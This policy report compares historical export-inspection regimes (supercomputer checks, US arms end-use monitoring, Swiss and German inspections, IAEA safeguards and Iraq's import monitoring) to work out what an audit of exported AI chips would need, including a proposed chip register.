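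The 1997 law let the President raise the notification threshold after reporting to Congress. At first, the threshold for inspection visits did not rise with it, so a computer could stop needing notification but still require a visit. In October 1999 Congress fixed this by tying the visits to the notification threshold.

| Date of change | License needed for tier 3 civilian buyers above | Notification needed above |
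|---|---|---|
| November 1997 | 7,000 MTOPS | 2,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | 6,500 MTOPS, from January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | 12,500 MTOPS, from August 2000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Notification ended in March 2001 |

The first increase alone eliminated most of the visits. According to the Cox committee, 77 percent of the American high-performance computers exported to China over the previous year ran below 4,000 MTOPS, and computers that slow needed no visit after January 2000.

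The government justified the increases by arguing that it could no longer control machines this common. It based the July 1999 levels on computers with four or eight Intel Pentium processors, which it expected to reach the market a year later. Buyers could also link ordinary computers into a powerful cluster, as India had done with the Param.

GAO agreed that fast computers were spreading, but it did not agree that the government had shown they could not be controlled. The administration had relied on manufacturers' forecasts instead of actual sales, and it had not defined "widely available". The computers also still had military value. Designers of the Joint Strike Fighter, an American combat aircraft, had used machines of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS. By May 2000, even military buyers in China could import machines that fast without a license.

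Bills to repeal the notification and verification duties were before Congress in 2001 (Congressional Research Service, 2003), but the provisions still appear in the U.S. Code. In 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with a new measure and deleted the separate section on high-performance computers from its regulations, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). But exporters must still report the serial numbers and end users of certain computers sent to tier 3, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *High performance computers*.

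### How AI chips differ

The most obvious difference is the number of units. Commerce struggled to check 390 computers in a year, whereas Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs alone would fill 17,000 servers at eight per server. Visiting every server would be impractical, but many share a building, so the number of sites is a fairer comparison. The 1998 computers were scattered among universities, telecommunications companies and other buyers.

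AI chips are also easier to move than the early Crays. A smuggler can take a server out of its rack, or a chip out of its server, and leave the rest in place. Checking a serial number on the outside of a machine therefore proves less than it did in 1998.

A visit is easier to justify now because the hardware is more expensive. The 434 computers that exporters proposed to sell to China in the first nine months of 1998 were worth about $97 million, or $223,000 each, while one of Nvidia's largest racks costs millions of dollars. But high prices also attract smugglers. Cray could not resell its outdated machine, whereas the order of AI chips listed by Epoch AI was resold for about twice the manufacturer's price. A single visit is therefore a weaker safeguard than it was for supercomputers.

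A chip audit would face some of the same pressure from obsolescence. The civilian license limit for tier 3 rose twelvefold in little more than three years because ordinary computers kept overtaking it. No ordinary office computer comes close to an H100, so that argument for dropping the checks is much weaker for AI chips. But new chips keep getting faster, and a fixed threshold would cover a growing stock of older ones. An audit law would need a way to release chips that no longer matter, preferably based on evidence of what they can still do rather than on manufacturers' forecasts. It would also have to account for clusters, since a buyer can link many weaker chips, much as India linked small computers.

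The old system's restrictions on remote use are the hardest part to copy. A safeguard plan could forbid remote access to a weather center's supercomputer because the center could manage without it, but a cloud company's business is selling remote access, and its chips may serve many customers. An inspector who finds every chip in place therefore learns even less about how the chips are used than inspectors in 1998 learned about how a supercomputer was used.

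## Checks on exported weapons, nuclear material and Iraq's imports

The inspectors who checked exported supercomputers needed permission from the buyer's government, and the 1997 law did not require a second visit. Other inspection systems have handled one or both of these problems better, though they also missed things, sometimes for years. Some arms exporters make the buyer agree to inspections as a condition of sale, and nuclear inspectors keep returning for as long as a country holds the material. In Iraq in the 1990s, inspectors had the right to go anywhere without notice.

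### Blue Lantern and Golden Sentry

The United States has separate programmes for checking exported weapons. Blue Lantern, a State Department programme, covers weapons that American companies sell abroad under license. Golden Sentry, a Defense Department programme, covers weapons that the government itself sells or gives to other countries.

The United States became the first country to inspect exported arms on site when it began Blue Lantern in 1990, according to *Post-shipment On-site Inspections* (Bromley, Héau and Maletta, 2022). The program's legal basis is section 40A of the Arms Export Control Act. The act calls for "reasonable assurance" that the recipient is complying with American requirements and using the goods properly, according to the National Law Review.

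A State Department check works much like a BIS end-use check. The department compares the parties to a proposed sale with a watch list of about 295,000 entities and picks out transactions that look doubtful. Staff at the US embassy then contact the buyer to confirm the order, and they may visit to see the goods or the planned storage site. They can do this before the license is issued, between licensing and shipment, or after delivery.

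The table's figures come from WTTL's *Blue Lantern End-Use Monitoring Report* and two summaries by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* and *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*.

| Fiscal year | Checks started | Cases closed | Share unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 305 | 226 | 30% |
| 2024 | 292 | 341 | More than a third |
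| 2025 | Over 390 | Over 350 | 27% |

These percentages do not measure how many weapons are diverted, because staff choose suspicious transactions to check and many checks happen before anything has shipped. In fiscal 2025 the most common reason for an unfavorable result was a refusal to cooperate, which occurred in 55 of about 95 unfavorable cases, up from 32 cases the year before. In 20 cases staff could not confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods, and in nine they could not confirm that the buyer existed.

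BIS would rate many of these cases "unverified", a separate and milder category. Blue Lantern treats a refusal as a failed check, which is the better rule because a buyer with something to hide then gains nothing by refusing. After an unfavorable result, the State Department can deny the license, remove the company from a pending one, add it to the watch list or refer the case to its compliance office.

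The programme's main weakness is that it depends on access. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the State Department suspended routine checks there and verified transactions by consulting the Ukrainian embassy in Washington, as WTTL reported. Visits resumed on a limited scale in fiscal 2023.

The Golden Sentry program is the closest thing the United States has to a standing audit. The DoD Office of Inspector General, the Defense Department's internal watchdog, traces the program to monitoring duties under the Arms Export Control Act and the Foreign Assistance Act. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency manages it, and military staff at US embassies monitor most equipment in the course of their other duties. For the most sensitive items, they must also do *enhanced end-use monitoring*, which means checking each item's serial number against the American record. They normally do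 this soon after delivery and then once a year, whether or not they suspect anything. These sensitive items include Javelin and Stinger missiles, certain drones and night vision devices, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Pentagon watchdog*.

Staff also use seals. If a missile container's original seal is intact, they can count the missile inside without opening the container. A seal on a server would be less convenient, since technicians need to open servers to replace parts.

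### Late inventories in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine strained this system beyond what it was built for. The United States sent Ukraine large numbers of weapons subject to close monitoring, but US staff could not safely travel to many of the places where the weapons were kept.

By June 2, 2023, Ukraine had received $1.699 billion worth of weapons subject to enhanced end-use monitoring. Inventories were late for $1.005 billion worth, or 59 percent, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024). The Inspector General found that the Defense Department had improved its monitoring since the invasion but had not fully complied with its own rules, including those for hostile environments.

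The evaluation did not examine whether any weapons had been stolen, misused or lost, as Task & Purpose pointed out, so a late inventory does not show that a weapon was missing. Some were probably in use at the front, and others had presumably been fired. A count by serial number therefore needs a way to record legitimate losses. The Inspector General addressed this problem in another report in June 2024, the *Evaluation of the DoD's Accountability of Lost or Destroyed Defense Articles*. Chip audits would face a milder version of the problem whenever a data center operator reports scrapping faulty processors.

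The Inspector General could calculate the 59 percent figure only because the Defense Department had a list of individual items and a due date for each count. Golden Sentry covers every item in the enhanced category, whereas BIS's records of end-use checks cover only selected transactions.

The United States was worse at following up on possible violations than at counting the weapons it had exported. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) reports that in February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 incidents that could amount to violations by foreign governments, involving the purpose, transfer or security of American weapons. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019, and it could not show that it had determined whether most of the known incidents met the legal criteria for a report. GAO also found that the State Department had not shared its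 findings with the embassy staff who could have prevented a repeat. Some of the 150 incidents may have been trivial, but without records of the department's decisions, neither Congress nor the embassies can tell which.

### Swiss inspections since 2012

In 2012 Swiss hand grenades turned up in the Syrian civil war. Switzerland had sold them to the United Arab Emirates, which had given them to Jordan, according to The Swiss Times' *India shows Swiss inspectors weapons mainly by video*. In response, the Swiss government acquired the power to check what buyers had done with Swiss weapons.

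The inspections enforce a promise called a *non-re-export declaration*. Under the *Ordinance of 25 February 1998 on War Material*, a foreign government that buys finished Swiss weapons must agree not to export, sell, lend or give them away without permission. According to the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO), Switzerland has been able to reserve the right to on-site checks when it grants an export license since November 1, 2012. The buyer therefore accepts the possibility of inspection before it receives the weapons, while it still has a reason to agree.

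SECO made 54 such visits in 35 countries between 2012 and early 2023, or about five a year. In 2024 it went to Bangladesh, Malta, Croatia, Serbia, Cyprus and India.

Countries that agreed to inspections have sometimes restricted them. India showed Swiss inspectors the weapons mainly by video. Swissinfo's *Jordan rebuffs Swiss arms control inspectors* reports that Jordan barred a delegation from seeing certain weapons in February 2025 and that there was "no trace" of some others. The delegation knew which weapons should have been there, so it could still identify the ones it hadn't seen.

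In July 2023, 645,000 rounds of Swiss sniper ammunition allegedly went to Ukraine through a private Polish company, in breach of Swiss rules (The Swiss Times, *More caution when exporting weapons to a private company*, 2024). The Swiss ordinance had concentrated on promises from governments, although a company in the middle of the chain could also send the goods on. Switzerland has since required a written declaration from the private recipient in such cases. AI chips typically pass through several intermediary companies, and a promise from the final data center would not bind a reseller that never delivers to it.

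On November 29, 2026, 54.3 percent of Swiss voters approved a law under which buyers will no longer need Swiss consent in every case before passing weapons on. Switzerland will ask for fewer declarations from buyers, though it will still demand one when foreign policy, neutrality or security requires it, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026). Inspectors have nothing to check without a declaration, and Swissinfo reported before the vote that visits could become less frequent.

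The reasons were partly commercial. Keaten's *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners* (2026) reports that the government and other supporters argued the defense industry needed the change. Swissinfo's *Swiss war materiel exports decline in 2023* cites an official's earlier statement that some European countries were holding back from buying Swiss weapons, in particular because of the declaration. Buyers who dislike the conditions on Swiss ammunition can easily buy it elsewhere. Buyers of the most powerful AI chips have fewer alternatives, so the United States can demand more of them while that remains true.

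Visits abroad also compete for resources with cheaper audits at home. The Swiss Federal Audit Office wanted SECO to carry out more audits of Swiss weapons manufacturers. SECO may inspect these manufacturers at any time but had treated them as a lower priority. Inspectors can't prove where a weapon is today from a manufacturer's records, but they can learn from them what to look for.

### Germany's small and clean record

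Germany decided in 2015 to introduce similar visits and made the first ones in 2017. They cover small arms, light weapons and certain other firearms sold to governments outside the EU, NATO and a few countries that Germany treats like NATO members. The buyer must agree to later inspections before Germany approves the export. The buyer also promises not to pass the weapons to another user, even within its own country, without German consent.

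Germany must tell the importing country the time and place of an inspection in advance, and both sides must agree on them, according to GRIP (2021), a Belgian research institute. At the time, two full-time officials from BAFA, the federal export control office, carried out all the inspections. The German embassy in the importing country helps with them.

BAFA made 12 visits in 12 countries between 2017 and 2023 and had no objections to any of the buyers, according to GKKE (2025), a church organization that publishes a yearly review of German arms exports. In 2024 BAFA inspected in seven countries, including Tunisia, Qatar and South Korea, but GKKE could not establish whether all of those visits ended without objections. In 2025 the inspectors went to Indonesia, India, Singapore and Brazil.

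Twelve clean visits are weak evidence that buyers keep their promises. If one buyer in five had broken its promise and BAFA had picked 12 buyers at random, it would have found nothing wrong about 7 percent of the time (0.8 to the power of 12). Advance notice makes a clean result even weaker evidence, since a buyer that had lent out its rifles could try to get them back before the visit. An announced visit can still catch a permanent transfer, because a buyer could not easily retrieve weapons it had sold to a militia.

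The German government's yearly arms export report, *Rüstungsexportbericht 2025* (Bundesregierung, 2026), gives a reasonable explanation for the low numbers. Germany approves few sales of small arms to these countries, delivery can come long after approval, and a visit makes sense only once the buyer has had the weapons for a while. Checks on AI chips would need different timing, because a smuggler may ship the chips on within weeks and they lose value as newer ones appear.

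Germany has an unusually clear rule for buyers that break their commitments. If a country breaks its promise about the weapons or turns away inspectors it had agreed to admit, Germany in principle stops supplying it with weapons of war and closely related equipment until the country fixes the problem. The cutoff applies to the whole country, which gives the buyer's government a reason to discipline the army unit or agency responsible.

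GKKE supports the visits but argues that Germany should also inspect larger weapons, and should be able to inspect in EU and NATO countries when there are concrete signs of illegal reexport. The Polish ammunition case supports the second demand, because Poland belongs to both the EU and NATO.

Few countries inspect weapons after exporting them. SIPRI (2021), the Stockholm peace research institute, counted at least eight besides the United States that had rules for such inspections and had carried out at least one. According to Bromley and colleagues, the obstacles are getting the importing country's consent, finding the staff and money, and showing that the benefits outweigh the costs. They also cite an analysis by Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces weapons in war zones, which found that most fully documented cases of diversion happened after shipment.

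### How nuclear safeguards work

Nuclear inspections also began as a condition of exports. In the 1950s the United States and other suppliers offered reactors and nuclear fuel to countries that promised to use them peacefully, and American officials inspected some of the sites. During the 1960s the United States handed many of these inspections over to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked organization founded in 1957. Buyers found international inspectors easier to accept than officials from the country that had sold them the reactor.

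The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, extended the inspections beyond imports. Article III requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA checks, known as *safeguards*, on all nuclear material in their peaceful programmes, including material they produced themselves. Each country signs an agreement with the IAEA, usually based on a model from the early 1970s.

The country first declares what nuclear material it has and describes the facilities that hold it. It then divides each facility into accounting areas and reports every movement in or out. At intervals the operator stops and takes a physical inventory, which inspectors check against the books. The central calculation is simple:

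*material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory*

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 30, it should have 90 kilograms left. If the inventory shows only 89.5, half a kilogram is unaccounted for. It could have been stolen, but plants handle plutonium as powder and liquid, some of which sticks to pipes, and measurements are never exact. Inspectors have to decide whether residue and measurement error can explain the gap.

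AI chips are easier to count than plutonium. If a data center starts with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and returns 500 to the manufacturer, it should hold 11,500. If only 11,400 are there, 100 are missing, and measurement error can't explain the difference. But missing plutonium is hard to replace with a convincing fake because inspectors measure its radiation, while a server with the right label may contain no working chips.

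The IAEA has set targets for how much missing material its inspectors should be able to detect, and how soon. The amounts are 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly what a country would need to make a first bomb. Inspectors aim to detect a loss of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month. The goal is three months for spent reactor fuel, which takes longer to turn into a weapon, and a year for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors check only a sample of items and use a formula to decide how many. No agency has published comparable targets for AI chips.

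Seals and cameras save inspectors from repeating measurements. After verifying a container of fuel, an inspector can seal it. The traditional metal seal has a unique pattern of marks inside, which staff photograph before use and check against the photograph when they remove the seal. Cameras record what happens between visits in places such as spent fuel ponds. If the seal is intact and the recordings show no removal, the earlier measurement still holds. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, the inspectors may have to measure again.

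This equipment works only while the host country leaves it in place. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 IAEA cameras, and the agency could no longer follow what was happening at the sites where they had been.

Nuclear inspections take place on a far larger scale than the arms inspections. IAEA staff make around 3,000 inspections and other verification visits a year, at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. This is possible because nuclear countries have accepted the visits as routine and operators keep accounts of their nuclear material in a standard format. For AI chips, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that BIS mostly has shipment records, which are cumulative and don't show how many chips a site holds today.

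### What inspectors missed in Iraq before 1991

Iraq ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and its safeguards agreement with the IAEA dates from 1972. Inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear center, near Baghdad, and checked the reactors and fuel Iraq had declared. In November 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they returned and found all the declared material in place.

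They were right about that, but Iraq had a large secret programme to produce material for a bomb. It was enriching uranium with giant magnets, a method the United States had used in the 1940s and then largely abandoned, and was also working on centrifuges. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, in undeclared buildings that the inspectors did not enter, and some at other sites, including a plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad.

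The inspections tested whether Iraq's declaration was correct, but not whether it was complete. On routine visits, inspectors checked declared material at agreed points in declared facilities. The IAEA could in principle request a *special inspection* elsewhere, but it needed a reason, and it had no independent intelligence and little practice in using open sources to find one. Better measurements at the declared reactors would not have helped, because Iraq was not taking the uranium for its secret plants from there.

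After invading Kuwait, Iraq also started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared fuel, which was under safeguards, hoping to build a single bomb quickly. The war stopped this before Iraq had got far. Inspectors would probably have noticed the missing fuel on their next visit, but that might have been too late to prevent the bomb.

The programme came to light after Iraq's defeat in 1991, when the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. That June, a team near Fallujah photographed trucks carrying the magnets away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

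In 1992 the IAEA's governing board confirmed that inspectors could demand access to undeclared sites. After finding discrepancies in North Korea's plutonium accounts, the agency demanded such access there in 1993. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The board reported North Korea to the Security Council, but the inspectors still did not get in.

In 1997 the IAEA adopted the *Additional Protocol*, a voluntary addition to a country's basic safeguards agreement. It requires countries to declare more of their nuclear activities, including uranium mines and the manufacture of certain equipment. It also gives inspectors access to more places, often with a day's notice or less, and allows them to take swabs that can reveal tiny traces of secret nuclear work. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force.

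A chip audit confined to declared data centers would miss undeclared chips in the same way. A smuggler could keep one site in order and send other chips elsewhere under a different company's name. But advanced chips come from only a few factories, and a buyer in Malaysia can't make an H100 the way Iraq could mine and process its own uranium. If a register recorded every chip leaving those factories, an undeclared chip would be listed without a known holder. The register would be least complete for chips sold before it began, and Malaysia and Singapore already hold many of these.

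### Following dual-use imports into Iraq

After the 1991 war, Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It still needed civilian equipment that could help rebuild them, such as fermenters, which can grow bacteria for vaccines or weapons. The Security Council therefore designed a system to follow such goods from the seller to the Iraqi user.

The Council adopted the system unanimously in resolution 1051 on March 27, 1996. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes its decisions binding, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves Export/Import Monitoring Mechanism* (1996). The IAEA ran the system for nuclear goods, and the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) ran it for chemical, biological and missile-related goods.

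The rules are in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 7 December 1995 from the Chairman of the Security Council* (1995). Suppose a French company wanted to sell a fermenter to a vaccine plant near Baghdad:

1. Iraq reported the planned purchase to a monitoring center in Baghdad, which passed the form to a joint UNSCOM and IAEA office in New York.
2. The New York office gave the transaction a unique number, and Iraq passed the number on to the French company.
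3. Before shipment, the French government sent New York its own form, naming the supplier, the item, the Iraqi user and the expected shipping date.
4. Copies of the paperwork traveled with the fermenter from the border to the plant.
5. Inspectors could tag the fermenter, enter it in the records for that site and come back later to see whether it was still there.

The system did not license sales, and governments remained free to add their own export controls. The UN wanted forms simple enough that governments would fill them in. The system's strength came from having two reports of the same sale, one from Iraq and one from the supplier's government. If France reported a fermenter that Iraq had not mentioned, inspectors knew to ask about it. To hide the sale completely, Iraq would have needed either the supplier to conceal it from the French government or the government to keep quiet as well.

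Any unreported covered item that inspectors found counted as a violation. The UN would strongly presume that Iraq had bought the item for banned purposes, and Iraq could lose it. Inspectors therefore did not have to prove what an undeclared fermenter was for. Under the same rule, a company found with unregistered AI chips would have to explain where they came from.

The drafters also considered smuggling through third countries, a real danger given that Jordan had intercepted missile guidance parts on their way to Iraq in November 1995. If goods were redirected to Iraq after leaving their country of origin, the transit country had to tell the New York office once it learned of the change. The same applied to goods in a customs warehouse. The rule depended on somebody noticing the change, so a smuggler who also lied to the transit country could avoid it.

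Inspectors also looked at Iraq's total imports. If Iraq imported more of an item than its civilian industry could plausibly use, inspectors could call on it to stop and recommend that all countries sign no new contracts for that item. An auditor of AI chips could similarly check whether a cloud company is buying far more servers than its power supply could run.

These checks were backed by a right to inspect any place in Iraq without notice and to have unopened shipments held until inspectors arrived. The document notes that no other import or export control had such powers. Besides the forms, the wider monitoring system included aerial surveillance, remote sensors, tags and seals. A United Nations (1995) report warned that no single element "would suffice to provide confidence". According to the UN Security Council meeting record, one delegate argued at the vote that the system would also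 help Iraq by encouraging foreign companies to trade with it again. A clean audit could likewise make it easier for an honest Malaysian cloud company to buy AI chips.

That argument never got a fair test, because the mechanism was meant mainly for the period after the Council eased sanctions, and broad sanctions stayed in place until 2003. Iraq also resisted giving inspectors access. Within three months of resolution 1051, the Council passed resolution 1060, which deplored Iraq's refusal to admit UNSCOM to certain sites. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British airstrikes, and did not return for almost four years.

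Iraq used the time to import missile parts. In January 2003 Hans Blix, then head of the UN inspectors, told the Council that Iraq had brought in 380 rocket engines despite the sanctions. After the invasion that year, American investigators found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear weapons programme. Inspections and sanctions together had evidently held Iraq back, though nobody knows how much the import forms contributed. Iraq accepted the system only after losing a war, and no country that buys AI chips is likely to grant inspectors similar powers.

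### Consent, counting and refusal

If a country refuses a check, Germany can stop further sales on its own, while the IAEA has to rely on the Security Council, whose permanent members can veto any action.

| System | Who consents | Who inspects | What inspectors count | What happens after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Lantern | The foreign buyer, when asked to cooperate | US embassy staff | Goods in selected sales | Unfavorable result; possible license denial and watch-listing |
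| Golden Sentry | The receiving government, in the transfer agreement | US military staff at embassies | Every item in the most sensitive categories, by serial number | Possible State Department investigation and report to Congress |
| Switzerland | The buyer's government, before export | SECO officials | Weapons from selected sales | Swiss authorities decide case by case |
| Germany | The buyer's government, before export | BAFA officials, with the German embassy | Selected small arms, light weapons and other firearms | In principle, no more weapons of war until the country resolves the matter |
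| IAEA safeguards | The country, by treaty and agreement | IAEA inspectors | All declared nuclear material, by weight and by item | The IAEA board can report the country to the Security Council |
| Resolution 1051 | Nobody; the Security Council imposed it on Iraq | UNSCOM and the IAEA | Reported dual-use imports, plus any unreported ones found | The Security Council can demand access and impose further measures |

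## What an audit must establish and the records it needs

Inspectors of weapons and nuclear material compare what they find with a list of what should be there. An auditor of AI chips needs such a list too, but a complete count would settle only part of the matter. A company can keep every chip in its racks and still break the terms of the sale. Avellar and Grunewald divide the task into three parts: where the chips are, who buys them or gets access to them, and what the computing power is for. Within those parts, an auditor has five questions to answer:

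1. Are the declared chips at the declared site?
2. Are they genuine and in working order?
3. Who owns and controls them?
4. Who uses them?
5. What do those users do with them?

Evidence of who uses the chips and for what is weaker than evidence of where they are. Avellar and Grunewald rate three of their six methods for checking location as high in effectiveness, but none of their four methods for checking users and uses above medium. These ratings are their own judgments, not test results.

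### Location: present and genuine

The auditor checks whether the chips are present by comparing serial numbers at the site with the list. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the company send its inventory, a map of the racks and its shipping and receiving logs before the visit. Even without a list, a visit can expose a large shortfall, for example if the building is too small for the number of chips the company bought. But a perfect match doesn't show where the chips will be next month, or whether the company has unlisted chips elsewhere.

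A matching label also doesn't prove that a working chip is behind it, as the alleged use of dummy servers in the Supermicro case illustrates. Better evidence comes from *attestation*, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a secret cryptographic key built into it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a quick screen and attestation as confirmation. A spare chip in a box can't attest until somebody installs it. Even if a chip is genuine and in the right building, it may belong to the wrong company.

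### User: owners and customers

A chip can change owners without being moved, so the evidence of ownership is mostly documents. These include sales contracts and company records that name the parent companies, the top executives and the *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately own or control the business. The auditor screens these names against government lists such as the Entity List, which names foreign parties subject to special license requirements. Commercial software can automate much of this screening, but it will miss a hidden owner if its company data is incomplete or old. Someone can also hold shares on another person's behalf without any public record of the arrangement.

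Avellar and Grunewald regard such checks as a way to screen buyers before a sale, not to monitor them afterwards. But an auditor could repeat the checks every year, which would be worthwhile because American license requirements now depend partly on where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and that can change after delivery.

At a cloud company, the owner of the chips and their users are usually different parties. Customer contracts, bills and usage logs can show which accounts used the chips and how heavily, but not who is behind each account. For example, a customer in Jakarta could be buying computing power for a firm in Shenzhen.

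Until recently, auditors often had no rule on remote users to check compliance with. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule narrowed that exemption, but its license requirement applies only if the supplier knows that a data center will serve companies from China, Macau or another embargoed country on a large scale.

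The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance* (TPP), BIS's measure of computing speed. That is roughly 570 chips with a TPP of 21,000 each, a little above an H200's. Data centers linked to work as one count together toward the threshold. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also covers a change of use after the original export. An answer about customers that was true at delivery can therefore become out of date, even if no chip moves.

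### Use: what the computing power is for

An auditor can compare a customer's declared purpose with its known business. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a biology laboratory that uses an unusual amount of computing power, which would be a reason to ask more questions. This comparison catches careless deception, but a determined smuggler can set up or buy a company whose business would explain the computing use.

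Looking only for heavy users of computing power could also mislead an auditor, because some of the most worrying projects, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, may not need an exceptional amount. In most cases the auditor will be able to report only that the use looks consistent with the declaration, which does not confirm it.

### The conditions in two American rules

An auditor can fail a company only for breaking a rule or a condition of the chip sale. Two BIS rules show what the agency has been willing to ask for.

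The first rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), created the *Data Center Validated End User* programme in October 2024. It allowed a data center operator that passed a review to receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. The programme was open to operators in countries where the chips needed a license, except countries under a US arms embargo. Applicants had to list their current and potential customers, and their governments had to give the United States assurances about safe and secure use.

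An approved operator had to report to BIS every six months. The reports were to include, as appropriate, its inventory of chips received under the programme, when they arrived and who received them, how it was using the computing power, and a list of its customers and what each did. The operator had to let American officials review its records on site. It could move chips only to another of its own approved locations, and it needed BIS's permission to send them to another country.

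This is the closest thing to a standing audit of AI chips that BIS has put into a regulation. The rule's conditions lapsed once the chips no longer needed a license, which released obsolete hardware. But it didn't set how often officials would visit. The inventory also left out any chips the operator had obtained in other ways, so a site could hold more chips than its reports showed.

It is unclear whether the validated end user programme still exists. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reworked it in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). *New BIS License Types C76* (2025), a government notice to exporters, lists the two resulting versions, for "universal" and "national" validated end users. BIS never enforced the rule, but in July 2026 the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, still contained the programme's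 supplements. Avellar and Grunewald describe the reporting duties as current. BIS rescinded most of the rule in November 2026, and the summary it published then doesn't mention validated end users. The programme was never going to reach many companies, since BIS expected only about ten applications when it issued the 2024 rule.

The other rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, covers direct exports to China and Macau of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. An applicant must meet nine requirements to get case-by-case review. Three mainly concern the chips' specifications and their supply in the United States. For example, the total computing performance of the exports may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers. A fourth requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample from every shipment before it leaves.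 The remaining five concern the buyer and its customers.

The table shows which conditions from the two rules an auditor could test after delivery.

| Condition | Rule | Could an auditor test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Report a current inventory | Validated end user | Yes, by counting and identifying the chips |
| Move chips only to the company's own approved sites | Validated end user | Yes, with records from both sites |
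| Maintain the physical security described in the application | Both | Yes, by visiting |
| Chips perform as the license states | H200 | Yes, by repeating the laboratory's test on a sample |
| Screen customers before giving them access | H200 | Largely, by examining a sample of customer files |
| Disclose certain customers | Both | Partly, by comparing the list with bills and logs; front companies could pass |
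| Keep computing power for barred customers below a threshold | Validated end user (an example of a possible condition) | Partly, with the same weakness |
| No military or weapons use | Both | Rarely, since most records show how much computing a customer did but not why |
| No transfer of trained AI models to undisclosed users | H200 | Rarely, since someone can copy a model and leave every chip in place |
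| Exports stay within half of American shipments | H200 | Yes, but from the seller's accounts and not at the site |

BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the H200 certifications by any method it considers appropriate. But the rule doesn't require the Chinese buyer to keep an inventory or admit inspectors. BIS could add those duties to individual licenses, though visits would still need China's consent, which was hard to get for supercomputers.

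Without visits, BIS depends heavily on what the buyer tells the exporter. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) warns exporters that a buyer's certification is not enough when other evidence suggests it is false. It also suggests they consider asking for new certifications periodically. That would at least give a later investigator dated statements to compare with the facts.

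### What a chip register would contain

Nearly every test in the table needs a reliable record of which chips the company should have. A *chip register* would record each controlled chip's identity, holder and declared location. BIS doesn't have one, and its general record-keeping rules don't oblige companies to keep inventory logs, according to Avellar and Grunewald, who propose a central register of serial numbers and owners, with each chip tied to a location. To support all five audit questions, each entry would need somewhat more:

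- the chip's serial number, model and cryptographic identity;
- the serial number of the server that contains it;
- the owner, its ultimate parent, and the operator of the site if that is another company;
- the address, down to the building;
- the license or exemption that covers the chip, with any conditions;
- its status, such as in transit, installed, in storage, under repair or scrapped;
- the dates of the last change and the last independent check.

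An audit needs records that link each server's number to the numbers of the chips inside it, because shipping papers may count servers while a repair may replace a single chip. Without that link, an auditor could confirm that 1,000 servers had arrived and still not know which 8,000 chips were inside.

The manufacturer would open the entry when the chip left the factory. The seller and the buyer would both report each resale, much as Iraq and the supplier's government both reported each import in the 1990s. For a relocation, the holder would report before the chips left and the receiving site would confirm their arrival. For a repair, the holder would give the serial numbers of the old chip and its replacement, and the manufacturer would confirm both.

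A claim that a chip was scrapped needs the strictest proof, because a company that has sold a chip to a smuggler can say that the chip broke. The holder could return dead chips to the manufacturer, or an approved recycler could certify that it had destroyed them.

CNAS has proposed a lighter duty, which it says BIS could impose under its existing powers. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* reports that companies would have a month from the start of a transaction to notify BIS if more than 100 items in export category 4A090 changed owner or location and a foreign company or place was involved. BIS would keep the notices in a database.

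The threshold would spare small buyers paperwork, but it is too high to catch smuggling through shell companies. Category 4A090 includes complete servers, so a sale of 100 servers with eight chips each would move 800 chips without a notice. A smuggler could also split a large order, though counting all of a company's transactions over 12 months would make that harder. Because of the month's delay, the chips could be in China before BIS heard about the sale, so the notices would be more useful for tracing a diversion than for stopping it.

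### Tracing chips through the paperwork

A register's accuracy depends on the reports companies send in, so the auditor has to compare it with other records. Following every chip through every document would be impractical, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest tracing a random sample in two stages.

In the first stage, the auditor checks that BIS authorized the export. They compare the license, or the exemption used instead, with the purchase order, the invoice, the buyer's statement about end use and the electronic filing that the exporter or its freight company must submit before shipment. The names, quantities and destinations should agree.

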